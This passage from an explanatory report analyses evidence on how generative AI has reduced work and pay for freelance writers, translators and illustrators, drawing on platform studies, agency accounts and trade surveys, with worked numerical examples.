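One of their results does seem to show a fall in pay. Total payments fell by about 27 percent and completed jobs by about 10 percent, so the average completed job would have paid about a fifth less. But the payments figure has the same weakness as Hui and colleagues' earnings figure. In a small submarket, losing the month's only completed job takes payments to zero, which is an enormous drop on a logarithmic scale. The freelancers' own records are more reassuring about pay. Among those with earlier earnings, exposure to ChatGPT cut the number of bids by 8.7 percent and left earnings per bid almost unchanged. But that average combines freelancers who moved into programming, whose earnings per bid rose, with others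 whose earnings per bid fell.

On balance, writers' early losses seem to have come mostly through the number of jobs. In the formulas, that would mean a high eS, with writers leaving quickly for other work, as the Flash specialists did. The timing doesn't fit that well, because clients left well before freelancers did. Looking only at the exposed submarkets, Liu and colleagues found that postings dropped by about 10 percent as soon as ChatGPT came out and then fell by about 4 percent a month. Bids did not drop at first, and then fell by only about 2 percent a month.

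A simpler explanation is that freelancers were slow to cut their rates. If so, the first months looked more like the fixed-price market described earlier, and some of the writers who lost jobs would have worked for less.

Writers who use ChatGPT themselves could have made up part of the loss by working faster, but Hui and colleagues could not measure this because their data recorded hours worked for only some of the jobs.

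### Writers outside the marketplaces

Marketplace records leave out novelists who live on advances and royalties, and copywriters who work for agencies or find their own clients. They also can't show whether a writer who lost work on Upwork replaced it elsewhere. Hui and colleagues cite earlier evidence that few freelancers use several platforms at once, but a copywriter may also have regular customers outside the platforms.

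Surveys by authors' societies and trade groups can reach these writers and cover things that no platform records, such as a client who used to send work every month and has stopped. They are a much weaker guide to how many writers have lost income, because writers choose whether to reply. Those who have lost work may be more eager to reply, or they may have left the trade and stopped reading the group's emails. If an association writes to 1,000 copywriters, 200 reply, and 80 of those say they have lost work to AI, the reported share is 40 percent. The true share could be as low as 8 percent if none of the other 800 had lost work, or as high as 88 percent if all of them had.

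Copywriters also rarely know why a client stopped calling. The client may have switched to ChatGPT, hired somebody cheaper or cut its marketing budget, and a survey records only the copywriter's best guess. Surveys usually lack a comparison group too. If 40 percent of copywriters say their income fell last year, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have said so in a year before ChatGPT, since freelance income goes up and down anyway. Surveys could avoid some of these problems by asking the same people the same questions every year, and by asking about total income before mentioning AI. They would still miss commissions that clients never offered to anyone.

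## Translation: lower rates and the agencies in between

Writers on freelance marketplaces lost jobs in the first months after ChatGPT, but there is little sign that their rates fell. Translators have lost jobs too, and some report large cuts in pay per word. Much of their work comes through language-service agencies, which take on projects from clients and hire freelancers to do them. When a machine makes translation cheaper, an agency can keep the saving or pass it on to the client, and it can also offer its translators less.

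### How post-editing lowers the rate

Suppose a maker of medical pumps needs a 10,000-word manual in Czech. It sends the manual to an agency, which quotes a price per word, finds a translator and takes responsibility for the result. The agency pays the translator a lower rate and keeps the difference to cover staff, software and profit. It typically offers a rate that the translator can accept or refuse, whereas freelancers on a marketplace name their own price.

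Under post-editing, the agency has a machine produce a draft and pays the translator only to correct it. The agency expects this to take much less time than translating from scratch, so it offers less. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, says in the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* that a big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. Another translator, of legal, financial and academic texts, says agencies in her field cut their rates per word by about half. These are two people's accounts of their own fields, and the average cut could be quite different.

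A translator whose rate per word is halved earns as much per hour as before if she works twice as fast. Čermoch would have to work more than three times as fast. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, says that checking a machine's draft properly means reading both texts at once, and that this is two or three times harder than translating. Translators can always speed up by checking less carefully, but then the client is harmed too, by mistakes it may not notice.

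### One job before and after

The prices in this example are illustrative, but the halving of the translator's rate comes from the second account above. The client pays 20 cents a word for the 10,000-word manual and the translator gets 11 cents, which leaves the agency 45 percent. RWS, a large British language-service company, had a similar gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of doing the work) of 45.7 percent in the first half of its 2024 financial year, according to *RWS Holdings confident despite weaker first half*. The machine's draft costs so little that the table leaves it out.

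| | Translated from scratch | Post-edited, client pays $1,450 | Post-edited, client pays $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $2,000 | $1,450 | $1,000 |
| Translator receives | $1,100 | $550 | $550 |
| Agency keeps | $900 | $900 | $450 |
| Agency's gross margin | 45% | 62% | 45% |

The translator loses $550 of income whatever the client pays. If competition between agencies is weak, the client's price might not fall at all, and the agency would keep $1,450. If competition is strong, the price falls to $1,000 or lower and the agency loses income too. At $1,000 its gross margin is still 45 percent, but it earns half as much from the job, so an agency's income may fall sharply even when its margin is steady.

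How much surplus the translator loses depends on how fast she can post-edit. Translating 2,500 words a day, she finishes the manual in four days and earns $275 a day. If she can post-edit 5,000 words a day, she still earns $275 a day but finishes in two days, and she needs another manual to fill the other two. If careful checking limits her to 3,500 words a day, she earns about $190 a day.

### Translators on the marketplaces

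*AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) compares translators on a popular freelance platform with construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could do little of. Each translator was matched with a designer who had similar experience, prices, ratings and past jobs. The study covered 2,276 freelancers from May to October 2022 and from January to October 2023. Relative to the designers, translators' monthly translation jobs fell by 9.0 percent and their earnings from those jobs by 29.7 percent. The fall in jobs grew from about 7 percent in January 2023 to about 12 percent in October.

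When the researchers allow for the two groups' different prior trends, both estimates shrink, to about 6 percent for jobs and 24 percent for earnings. Another method of constructing the comparison group reduces them to 5 and 15 percent.

The gap between the two figures more likely comes from months without work, which also distorted Hui and colleagues' earnings figure for writers, than from a collapse in pay per job. Qiao and colleagues also use a logarithmic scale, on which a month with one $300 job presumably converts to about 5.7 and an empty month to 0. If six more months in every hundred became empty, the average would fall by 0.34, almost the whole estimated effect of 0.353. A fall of 5.7 percentage points in translation's share of each freelancer's jobs, which they set to zero in months without any jobs, supports this reading. Before matching, translators had a translation job in only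 about 19 months of every hundred, so losing six would be a large drop even if the matched group was somewhat busier.

Web developers in the same study gained jobs and earnings. To explain the difference, Qiao and colleagues built a model in which better AI lowers both a freelancer's cost per job and the price that clients are willing to pay. If a job costs a freelancer $100 of effort and an improvement in AI saves $10 of that, the freelancer gains if clients' willingness to pay falls by $4 and loses if it falls by $15. The researchers assume that willingness to pay falls faster and faster as AI improves, so each occupation has an inflection point after which every further improvement hurts freelancers. They argue that the first ChatGPT was already past that point for translation but not for web development.

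The model holds the number of freelancers fixed, so it leaves out how post-editing changes who does the work. According to the Financial Times, many experienced translators refuse post-editing, and people with less skill and experience take it. Qiao and colleagues also found that experienced translators were more likely to leave the platform. Agencies can therefore keep rates low even when their best translators leave, as long as clients accept the quality.

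In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) studied demand across a whole platform by sorting more than 3 million job postings into 116 clusters of similar skills. With help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they labeled 12 clusters as replaceable, meaning that a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as an expert. Most of these were kinds of writing and translation. After ChatGPT came out, postings in the replaceable clusters fell by 24 percent relative to 45 clusters that language models barely affected. Demand in those 45 clusters was growing, so the actual number of replaceable postings fell by less. The researchers put that fall at 7 percent by subtracting one percentage from another, but combining their estimates properly gives about 11 percent.

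Postings for translation between Western European languages fell by 23 percent relative to the unaffected clusters. Postings for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, which language models handled less well, held up better, and those for Spanish translation and localization did not fall significantly. Teutloff and colleagues advise caution with figures for single clusters, because some clusters were already following their own trends before ChatGPT.

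Teutloff and colleagues also estimate that posted budgets for replaceable work fell by 12 percent, with a margin of error from a 23 percent fall to almost no change. Because this change was not significant, they argue that clients kept offering the same price. Applicants per posting rose by about 22 percent, which would normally push rates down. The researchers had no data on what clients finally paid.

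The Financial Times reports a larger fall, of almost 50 percent, in new translation projects in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The figure comes from the Online Labour Index, an Oxford project that tracks postings on the main marketplaces. It covers a longer period and has no comparison group. Teutloff and colleagues collected their postings through the same project, so the figure doesn't independently confirm their result.

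### Losses that began before ChatGPT

Machine translation was taking work from translators long before 2022. The number of interpreters and translators in the US had been growing fast, but according to the Financial Times it almost stopped growing around 2010, when Google Translate was becoming popular. Their pay also began to slip relative to the average around then.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. Translator employment was lower where people used Google Translate more. But people may use it more because translators are scarce, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the use of Google Translate but should have no other influence on translators' jobs, and found the same relationship. Better machine translation also reduced employers' demand for Spanish,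 Chinese, Japanese, French and German skills in other occupations. In an article for Convoco, Llanos-Paredes and Frey estimate that without machine translation, employers would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

A local comparison probably misses some of the loss. If a company in Boston stops using a translator in Denver, Denver loses the job even if nobody there uses Google Translate more. But translators' losses began before generative AI, so it cannot be the cause of everything that has happened to them since 2022.

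The trend in official employment figures depends heavily on the dates chosen. Planet Money (2024), an economics program on US public radio, reported Census Bureau data in which the number of interpreters and translators grew by 11 percent between 2020 and 2023, and concluded that their jobs were not "cratering". But 2020 was a pandemic year, and total US employment also grew by about 9 percent over the period. Newer figures from the Financial Times show that translators' share of US employment is now almost 20 percent below its peak, and that their typical pay is consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time. These figures cover only employees, and freelancers, who lack long-term contracts, have probably done worse.

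There is less evidence on freelancers' own incomes. Llanos-Paredes and Frey cite a 2024 survey in which over 75 percent of translators feared that generative AI would reduce their income, but this figure measures worry rather than earnings.

### What happened to an agency's profits

Revenue at the agency RWS fell by 4 percent to £690.1 million in the year to September 2025, according to its *Results for the year ended 30 September 2025* (2025). Its pre-tax profit, before one-off items, fell by 43 percent to £60.4 million. RWS attributed the fall in profit to weaker revenue, lower gross margins and exchange rates, according to Sharecast News' *Profits tumble as RWS refocuses on AI* (2025). After an £88 million write-down of its assets, RWS made a pre-tax loss of £99.7 million. Its language-services division grew, after adjusting for currency and acquisitions, but RWS's *Trading Statement and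 Notice of Results* (2025) credits that growth to TrainAI, a business that prepares and checks data for companies building AI systems.

The next half-year looked different. RWS had reorganized itself by then, with its translation and localization work in a segment called Transform. These figures come from RWS's *Half Year Report for the Six Months ended 31 March 2026* (2026), except that the costs are simply revenue minus profit:

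| Transform segment, six months to March | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £226.4m | £210.1m |
| Costs | £217.7m | £199.9m |
| Operating profit before one-off items | £8.7m | £10.2m |

RWS's translation revenue fell by £16.3 million in the half-year. Roughly £10 million of that was a decline in business, and most of the rest came from exchange rates. Costs fell by £17.8 million, so profit rose. Measured this way, the people and firms that RWS pays bore the whole decline in revenue, rather than its owners. Exchange rates also account for some of the fall in costs, since RWS has costs in many currencies.

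RWS attributes the higher profit to more efficient delivery and lower overheads, and says gross profit in the segment fell. Across the whole group, staff numbers, excluding freelancers, dropped from 7,990 to 7,499 while RWS moved more work to offshore centers. Employees therefore bore some of the loss. Freelancers may have borne more, through lower rates or fewer words to translate, but RWS's accounts don't show this because they don't separate payments to freelance translators from other costs.

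RWS's shareholders have also lost income. The company paid £17.1 million in dividends during the half-year, down from £36.9 million a year earlier, and cut the next dividend from 2.45 pence a share to 1.75. It says it is investing the money in technology, so part of the reduction is a bet on future profit. The segment's profit excludes one-off costs, mostly for restructuring and new computer systems, which came to £11 million across the group.

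RWS's overall gross margin fell from 43.3 to 41.6 percent, but this is not clear evidence that cheaper translation is squeezing the agency. RWS attributes the fall mainly to the growth of TrainAI, which has lower margins, and to a weaker comparison in its software business. TrainAI is nevertheless where the company is gaining. Revenue in the segment that contains it rose from £68.7 million to £99.4 million, and profit from £13.7 million to £16.3 million. An agency with clients among AI developers can replace translation revenue in this way, but a small agency may have no such clients, and a freelance translator would have to take up data work herself.

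RWS's translation clients are paying less in total, and the company's translation business has stayed profitable by spending less on the work. In that respect its accounts fit the table's last column, though one company's accounts can't show what has happened across the industry.

### Whether cheaper translation creates more work

Cheaper translation should lead clients to translate things they once left in one language, such as customer reviews, internal memos and old product manuals. Llanos-Paredes and Frey report that the US translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, even as machine translation spread. That is an increase of about 10 percent, but US consumer prices rose by about 18 percent over the same period. Unless the figures already allow for inflation, the industry shrank by about 6 percent in real terms.

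Translators' earnings depend partly on how much of the cut in their rate reaches the client. In the 10,000-word example, their rate halves, so they need twice as many words to earn the same total. If the client's price also halves, to $1,000, an elasticity of demand of 1 is enough to double the number of words. If the agency keeps its $900 and the price falls only to $1,450, the elasticity would have to be about 2.2. An agency that keeps its fee unchanged therefore limits the new demand that might have made up for its translators' lower rates.

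RWS does not report how many words it translates. If its prices had fallen by 20 percent, for example, the 4.6 percent decline in Transform's revenue (adjusted for currency and acquisitions) would imply about 19 percent more work. Demand would have risen and clients would have benefited, even though they spent less with RWS than before.

Translators earn nothing from the extra words if no human checks them. In the example, if the number of words doubles and a third of them go straight from the machine to the reader, translators' total income would be a third lower than before post-editing. The Financial Times' reporting suggests that more companies are dropping post-editing because they are satisfied with the machine's output. In November 2026 RWS launched Weava, a platform that decides which content gets AI review and which gets human review.

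People are most likely to keep the work in which mistakes are expensive. *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (Stephany, 2026) gives the example of legal translators, who sell their knowledge of legal terms and of the risks of getting a phrase wrong. If cheap machine translation leads more companies to trade across borders, some will need contracts that a lawyer in another country can rely on, and legal translators would earn money from translating them. Translators of hotel reviews would gain much less, because clients can accept the machine's version despite its mistakes.

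## Illustration and stock images: human work crowded out

Translators have lost income partly because agencies cut their rates, but stock-image libraries, which license ready-made pictures to businesses, usually charge a fixed price that is the same for almost every picture. Photographers and illustrators who sell through these libraries lose income when buyers pick somebody else's picture.

### A rule that let AI images into some markets

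In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest stock-image platforms, which holds almost half a billion images and videos. Subscribers pay monthly for a set number of pictures, and the artist receives 33 percent of the price per picture. On a $30 plan for ten pictures, the artist earns about $1 each time a subscriber uses one.

In December 2022 the platform announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labeled them, and the change took effect about six months later. Because of copyright concerns, the platform kept AI images out of editorial content, which covers pictures of real brands and pictures for news stories. This gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group. They collected 3.3 million images from 1,841 search keywords and treated each keyword as a market. They compared 395 brand markets, such as Starbucks and Chanel, where artists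 could not sell AI images, with the rest, such as "tennis ball," where they could. The two kinds of market had followed similar trends before the announcement.

The labels are probably accurate, because the platform checks uploads for AI, suspends artists who mislabel their work and removes all their pictures. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not how many times, so they counted images that had sold at least once. They argue that few images sell twice, because buyers want pictures that nobody else has used, and 73 percent had never sold.

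Goldberg presented newer estimates in May 2026, in a talk for the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), and the talk's abstract includes them. The table compares them with the 2025 version. The 78 percent rise in new images and 39 percent rise in sales in the 2025 introduction are changes in logarithms, so the table converts them to ordinary percentage changes.

| Effect of allowing AI images | 2025 version | May 2026 version |
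|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

In both versions, the market grew and human-made work shrank, but the estimates of growth are much less stable than those of human losses. In 2025 the researchers reported that AI images made the selection more varied, whereas the 2026 abstract describes them as heavily concentrated in similar kinds of picture, which may limit their value to buyers. Human artists responded by moving into niches.

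Part of the decline in human work began before AI images went on sale. In the 2025 version, new human-made images fell by about 14 percent during the six months after the announcement, compared with about 20 percent later. Artists may have given up in anticipation. Image generators outside the platform, several of which came out in 2022, may also have already been reducing uploads in the ordinary markets.

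The change could also have affected the brand markets. If photographers who stopped photographing tennis balls switched to Starbucks cups, the comparison would overstate the crowding out. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with more weight on brand markets whose pictures looked least like those in the ordinary markets, and the results were largely the same.

In the 2025 version, human-made uploads fell less in markets made up mostly of pictures of people (about 17 percent) than elsewhere (about 23 percent), even though total uploads grew faster in the markets for people, by 145 percent compared with 87 percent. The platform requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in a picture, which is awkward for AI images because an invented face may resemble a real person. Goldberg and Lam suggest that the release gives human artists a way to set their work apart.

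### What a single price does to the losses

Suppose an ordinary market had 100 sales a month before AI, each at $3, of which the artist received $1. Applying the 2026 percentages gives:

| Per month | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made pictures sold | 100 | 72 |
| AI pictures sold | 0 | 110 |
| Buyers pay | $300 | $546 |
| Artists receive for human-made pictures | $100 | $72 |
| Artists receive for AI pictures | $0 | $110 |
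| Platform keeps | $200 | $364 |

Artists lose $28 on human-made pictures, and the buyers who still choose those pictures save nothing, as in the fixed-price case described earlier.

Artists who stay in the market earn less for the same effort. Human-made uploads fell by 15 percent and sales by 28 percent, so sales per upload fell by about 15 percent. The abstract reports a 5 percent decline in the sales rate, which is probably 5 percentage points, because the 2025 version measured it that way. Before AI, about 24 percent of new pictures in the ordinary markets sold. On that reading, a photographer who uploads 100 pictures a month would sell about 19 instead of 24.

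Some artists who sell fewer human-made pictures now sell AI pictures as well or instead. For every 100 artists active in a market before the change, 147 are active after it, of whom 71 don't use AI and 76 do. Even if the other 29 original artists all switched to AI, at least 47 of the 76 must be new to that market. They may not be new to the platform, since AI makes it easy for someone who photographs dogs to start selling pictures of tennis balls. In the example, then, the $110 from AI pictures goes to a mix of displaced artists, established artists from other markets, and newcomers.

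Buyers gain from choice rather than from lower prices. Goldberg and Lam measured quality by training a model on images from before the change to predict which would sell, then using it to score later images. By this measure, the average new image improved by 10 percent in the 2026 version of the paper. The average human-made image improved by 2 percent, probably because weaker artists left. The score reflects what buyers wanted before AI images existed, so it could miss a growing dislike of pictures that look generated. But buyers licensed AI images in large numbers, which suggests they found them useful.

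The dollar value of this gain is unknown, because economists usually estimate what a purchase is worth to buyers from how they respond to price changes, and here the price never changed. Some buyers may even be worse off. In the 2025 version, the human-made images on offer got detectably better, but the ones buyers chose did not. Goldberg and Lam think the influx of AI images made the good human ones harder to find.

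The platform clearly sold more pictures, but the $364 in the table is calculated as if every extra sale brought in another $3 of subscription money. If existing subscribers used more of the pictures they had already paid for, buyers would still pay $300 in total and the platform would pay artists $182, leaving it with $118. The policy raises the platform's profit only if enough of the extra demand comes from new subscribers or larger plans. Goldberg and Lam conclude that the policy attracted new buyers, which would make a net gain likely.

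### Illustrators on Pixiv

Many illustrators earn nothing from stock libraries and instead post pictures online for free, build an audience, and sell to it. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied this kind of work on Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, which had more than 100 million registered users by 2024.

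On October 3, 2022, an American company released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, AI had produced about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics. A comic character's hair and clothes need to stay the same from panel to panel, and the generator changed such details each time it ran. Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators. They analyzed 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023, concentrating on people who had posted before the launch.

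Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists'. Kim and colleagues used Poisson regression, a method for counts that can handle months in which an artist uploads nothing, so this percentage doesn't have the distortion found in the earnings figures for writers and translators.

They also looked separately at commercial creators, people who linked to a site selling their work in more than half of their posts. Only 2.3 percent of the illustrators met this definition. Uploads by commercial illustrators fell by 14.3 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for other illustrators. The 14.3 percent figure compares commercial illustrators with commercial comic artists, whose uploads rose by about 12 percent relative to other comic artists' after the launch. Measured against those other comic artists, commercial illustrators' uploads fell by only about 4 percent. The 14.3 percent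 estimate is right if commercial illustrators would otherwise have shared in the growth, but too high if the growth had causes specific to comics, such as a revival of comics fairs after the pandemic.

The most prolific 1 percent of illustrators, who posted about 12 or more pictures a month, cut back the most, by about 15 percent. Those in the less prolific half posted about 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced people with sketches and details, though they call this speculative. They also note that earlier studies found that uploads by popular and professional artists fell by 21 to 38 percent, and that such samples overstate the change for the average artist. Popular artists matter disproportionately for income, however, because many of the others never earned anything from their pictures.

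Under 0.5 percent of established illustrators used AI for more than half of their posts after the launch, although this figure leaves out anyone who used it only for rough sketches. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90 percent of all AI-generated content. The newcomers who relied on AI each posted about 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as the average established illustrator.

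AI adoption has increased since early 2023, when the data end. In a survey of 1,033 creative workers by Envato, a company that sells stock images and design tools, 58 percent said they use AI every day. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) reports that only one in four saw any financial benefit. This could be because everybody's costs fall and competition passes the savings on to clients, or equally because many of them use AI for chores that clients never pay for.

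### How lost attention becomes lost income

Pixiv users can bookmark pictures they like, which saves them to a personal collection. After NovelAI launched, monthly bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5 to 32.4 percent relative to comics, depending on the method. The two groups had already diverged shortly before the launch, when an unusually large comics fair drew attention to comic artists, so some of the gap may be unrelated to AI.

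A comparison across subjects makes competition from AI a more convincing explanation. Much of the art on Pixiv is fan art of franchises such as Pokémon, and AI users posted far more heavily in some franchises than in others. For each franchise, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations posted after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations posted before it. Where this ratio was 0.1 higher, the fall in bookmarks per picture was about 11 percent larger. The corresponding figure for uploads was about 1.5 percent and only marginally significant. Illustrators in the most affected areas spread their work over more franchises and stopped using some of the descriptive tags common on AI pictures.

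Artists earn nothing directly from bookmarks, but some people who save a picture go on to buy a monthly subscription to the artist's other work, commission a picture, or order a printed book. Pixiv takes a 10 percent fee on the subscriptions and commissions it handles. Kim and colleagues have no data on earnings, but a hypothetical example shows how the loss could build up.

Suppose an illustrator posts four pictures a month, and each gets 75 bookmarks. If one bookmark in a hundred leads to a $5-a-month subscription, she gains three subscribers a month. If 5 percent of subscribers cancel each month, her subscriber count will level off at 60, when three join and three leave each month. After the commission, she earns $270 a month.

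If bookmarks per picture then fall by 30 percent, she gains 2.1 subscribers a month instead of 3, and her total gradually falls toward 42. A year later she has about 52 and earns about $233, 14 percent less than before. Her income eventually settles at $189, 30 percent less than before, or at $170 if she also posts 10 percent less often because each picture brings in less.

An income survey taken in the first year would therefore miss more than half of the eventual loss. The example assumes, though, that the viewers who leave were as likely to subscribe as those who stay. If AI pictures mostly drew away casual browsers while loyal fans kept following her, her income could fall by much less than 30 percent.

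### What illustrators report

In a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, 46 percent of the 549 respondents said they had lost a job because a client chose generative AI, up from 32 percent in 2025, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报 in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). More than half said their illustration income had fallen in the past 12 months, and 22 percent said it had fallen by more than half.

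Among respondents who knew they had lost work and could estimate the loss, more than half put it at £2,500 or more over the year, two-fifths at £5,000 or more, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more. Since 46 percent of the 549 respondents is about 250 people, at most about 100 people, or 18 percent of all respondents, reported losing £5,000 or more.

Some of the harm to illustrators comes from worse terms rather than lost jobs. About 31 percent of respondents reported pressure to lower their fees, and 27 percent said clients wanted work sooner. Clients had asked 36 percent to copy, alter or redraw an AI-generated image, which is similar to translators' post-editing of machine translations. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) includes comic artists among those affected. The need for consistent characters protected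 comic artists on Pixiv in 2022, but it no longer protects them fully.

The survey has the same weakness as the surveys of writers, because illustrators chose whether to answer. The Association of Illustrators asked recipients of its questionnaire, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, to pass it on, so nobody knows how many people saw it but did not answer. The Association invited answers from people AI had not affected, but it also told them that the results would support campaigning and talks with the government.

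The rise from 32 to 46 percent is shaky too, because the mix of respondents can change from year to year. Among those who considered themselves part of a marginalized group, 60 percent had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the others. For the total to be 46 percent, about 42 percent of respondents must have considered themselves part of a marginalized group. If only 20 percent had, the same rates of lost work would have given a total of 41 percent.

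Adding up the reported losses would also count some jobs more than once. If a publisher asks three illustrators to quote for a £1,000 book cover and then generates it with AI, all three may report a lost £1,000 job, although only one would have been paid. The association also warns in its report against blaming AI for everything, because a weak economy and shrinking creative budgets have hurt illustrators at the same time.

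PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that about 600 of the roughly 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers answered a survey, and that 58 percent of respondents had lost work to AI. So at least 12 percent of all members had lost work. The same respondents reported a 10 percent rise in income over the year, even as their commissions fell. Photographers can lose work to AI without their total income falling, so the share who have lost work does not measure how many are poorer.

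### Pictures that replace no sale

People who doubt that AI has harmed illustrators much point out that most AI images don't replace human work. When OpenAI released a new image generator in March 2025, people used it to redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli, and OpenAI gained a million users in an hour. Hardly any of them would have paid an illustrator for the picture.

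The stock-image results partly support the doubters. In the example market, artists sold 110 AI pictures and lost 28 sales of human-made ones. If each lost sale went to an AI picture, about a quarter of the AI pictures replaced human work and the rest met demand the platform hadn't served before. The 2025 estimates imply that closer to two-fifths replaced human work. The share may be higher still, because sales grew proportionally more in small markets, so growth across the whole platform was probably lower than the average percentage suggests. Even so, most AI pictures sold in these markets probably didn't displace a human-made stock picture.

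Sales of human-made pictures still fell by 28 percent, regardless of how many other AI pictures there were. Market growth benefits buyers and artists who sell AI pictures, but photographers who don't use AI receive none of it.

A sale that is new to the platform may have replaced work elsewhere. Some of the new buyers could have come from rival libraries, where the same photographers often sell, and others might once have commissioned a picture. In the example market, total sales grew by 82. If one in a hundred of those extra sales replaced a $300 commission, illustrators would lose $246 in fees, almost nine times the $28 that artists lose on stock sales. Goldberg and Lam's data don't capture such losses, because commissions don't go through stock libraries. On freelance marketplaces, Demirci and colleagues and Hui and colleagues found declines in image work, but Liu and colleagues found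 none.

An AI picture can cost an illustrator money without replacing a sale. Everything on Pixiv is free to look at, so an AI picture posted there doesn't immediately deprive anyone of a fee. But it takes up some of the viewer's time, and an illustrator who would otherwise have had that attention may gain one fewer subscriber months later.

Christos Makridis, a researcher at the polling company Gallup, argues that early data show the arts industry reorganizing around AI without a collapse in artistic work. On the stock platform, the total number of active artists rose by 47 percent even as the number working without AI fell by 29 percent.

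## Which freelancers lose most, and which gain

Early evidence suggests that AI hurts the best freelancers at least as much as others, even though clients who still pay for a human presumably want a good one. Hui and colleagues found that top-rated freelancers lost at least as much as the rest. Qiao and colleagues found that ChatGPT hurt experienced translators more than inexperienced ones, and suggest that experience brings little advantage once a machine translates well, so the translators who used to win the most work had the most to lose. Among web developers, experience made no difference.

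### What counts when clients hire

Those studies end in 2023. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from the start of 2021 to March 2026. Each had started at least one contract in 2022, and together they won 2.26 million contracts over the whole period.

Siddiq and Zhang divided each freelancer's profile into four parts: self-presentation (title, description and skills), credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), reputation (earlier Upwork contracts and feedback), and hourly rate. They used software to convert the text into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, so they didn't have to decide in advance which words mattered. Then, for each quarter, they fitted a model that uses the four parts to predict how many contracts a freelancer wins.

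Siddiq and Zhang fitted the model with all 16 possible combinations of parts and averaged how much adding each part changed a freelancer's prediction. This average, called a Shapley value, measures the part's contribution. For example, if adding a translator's credentials raises her predicted contracts by 10 percent on average, her credentials contribute 10 percent. Finally, they used a difference-in-differences to compare how the contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in fields with high and low exposure to language models. Translation has the highest exposure score, and audio production has a score of zero.

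Relative to a field with no exposure, contracts in the most exposed fields fell by 7.0 percent. Self-presentation, credentials and reputation together contributed 7.8 percent less, and the hourly rate contributed 1.1 percent more. The changes grew over time, reaching 10.1 and 1.8 percent in the last year of data.

UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* summarizes the main result as experience and credentials becoming 7.8 percent less important in predicting who got hired, but the figure is a share of predicted contracts, not of their earlier influence. Profile text also reveals the freelancer's trade. If clients bought fewer translations but chose among translators exactly as before, the model would attribute the drop to titles, past jobs and earlier contracts that mention translation, lowering the contribution of all three.

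A more direct test is whether strong freelancers lost their lead. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with stronger profiles or higher rates won more contracts. Siddiq and Zhang split the sample in half by strength of profile and found that, in the most exposed fields, the gap between the halves narrowed by 6.2 percent relative to unexposed fields, and by 10.3 percent by the final year. When they split the sample by hourly rate, the gap narrowed by 3.2 percent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and by 7.9 percent in the final year.

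UCLA Anderson Review describes the last figure as a 7.9 percent increase in contracts won by less expensive workers, but a gap can narrow while both sides lose. Contracts in the most exposed fields were 9.6 percent lower in the last year, relative to unexposed fields. If each half of the sample makes up about half of the freelancers in those fields, the estimates imply these changes:

| Freelancers in the most exposed fields | Change in contracts by the last year |
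|---|---|
| Stronger profiles | −14% |
| Weaker profiles | −5% |
| Higher hourly rates | −13% |
| Lower hourly rates | −6% |

Cheaper freelancers won a larger share of a shrinking amount of work. Contract losses are probably somewhat larger than these percentages, because Siddiq and Zhang added one to every count so they could take logarithms even for the many quarters with no contracts.

The profiles come from a single snapshot in March 2026, so, as in Hui and colleagues' data, freelancers who had already closed their accounts are missing. The snapshot also misses earlier rate changes. A translator who cut her rate from $40 to $25 in 2024 to keep her clients looks as if she had always charged $25. Some of the apparent shift toward cheap freelancers could therefore come from freelancers lowering their rates. Siddiq and Zhang reply that the rates freelancers earned on hourly contracts before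 ChatGPT match their 2026 rates closely, with a correlation of 0.85. But that check leaves out the 61 percent of contracts that had a fixed price.

They also shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 fields 2,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such results. In the last year of data, the gap by profile changed at least as much as observed in 17 percent of shuffles, and the gap by rate did so in 12 percent. Both gaps narrowed that much in only 0.5 percent. Either result alone is weak evidence, so the case for a shift depends on finding both.

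None of this applies directly to illustrators. The scores measure exposure to language models. Graphic design scores zero and illustration close to zero, so both are effectively in the comparison group. Writing has about three-quarters of translation's exposure. Because Siddiq and Zhang assume that effects grow in proportion to exposure, their estimates for writers are about three-quarters as large as those for translators.

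### When anyone can write a good proposal

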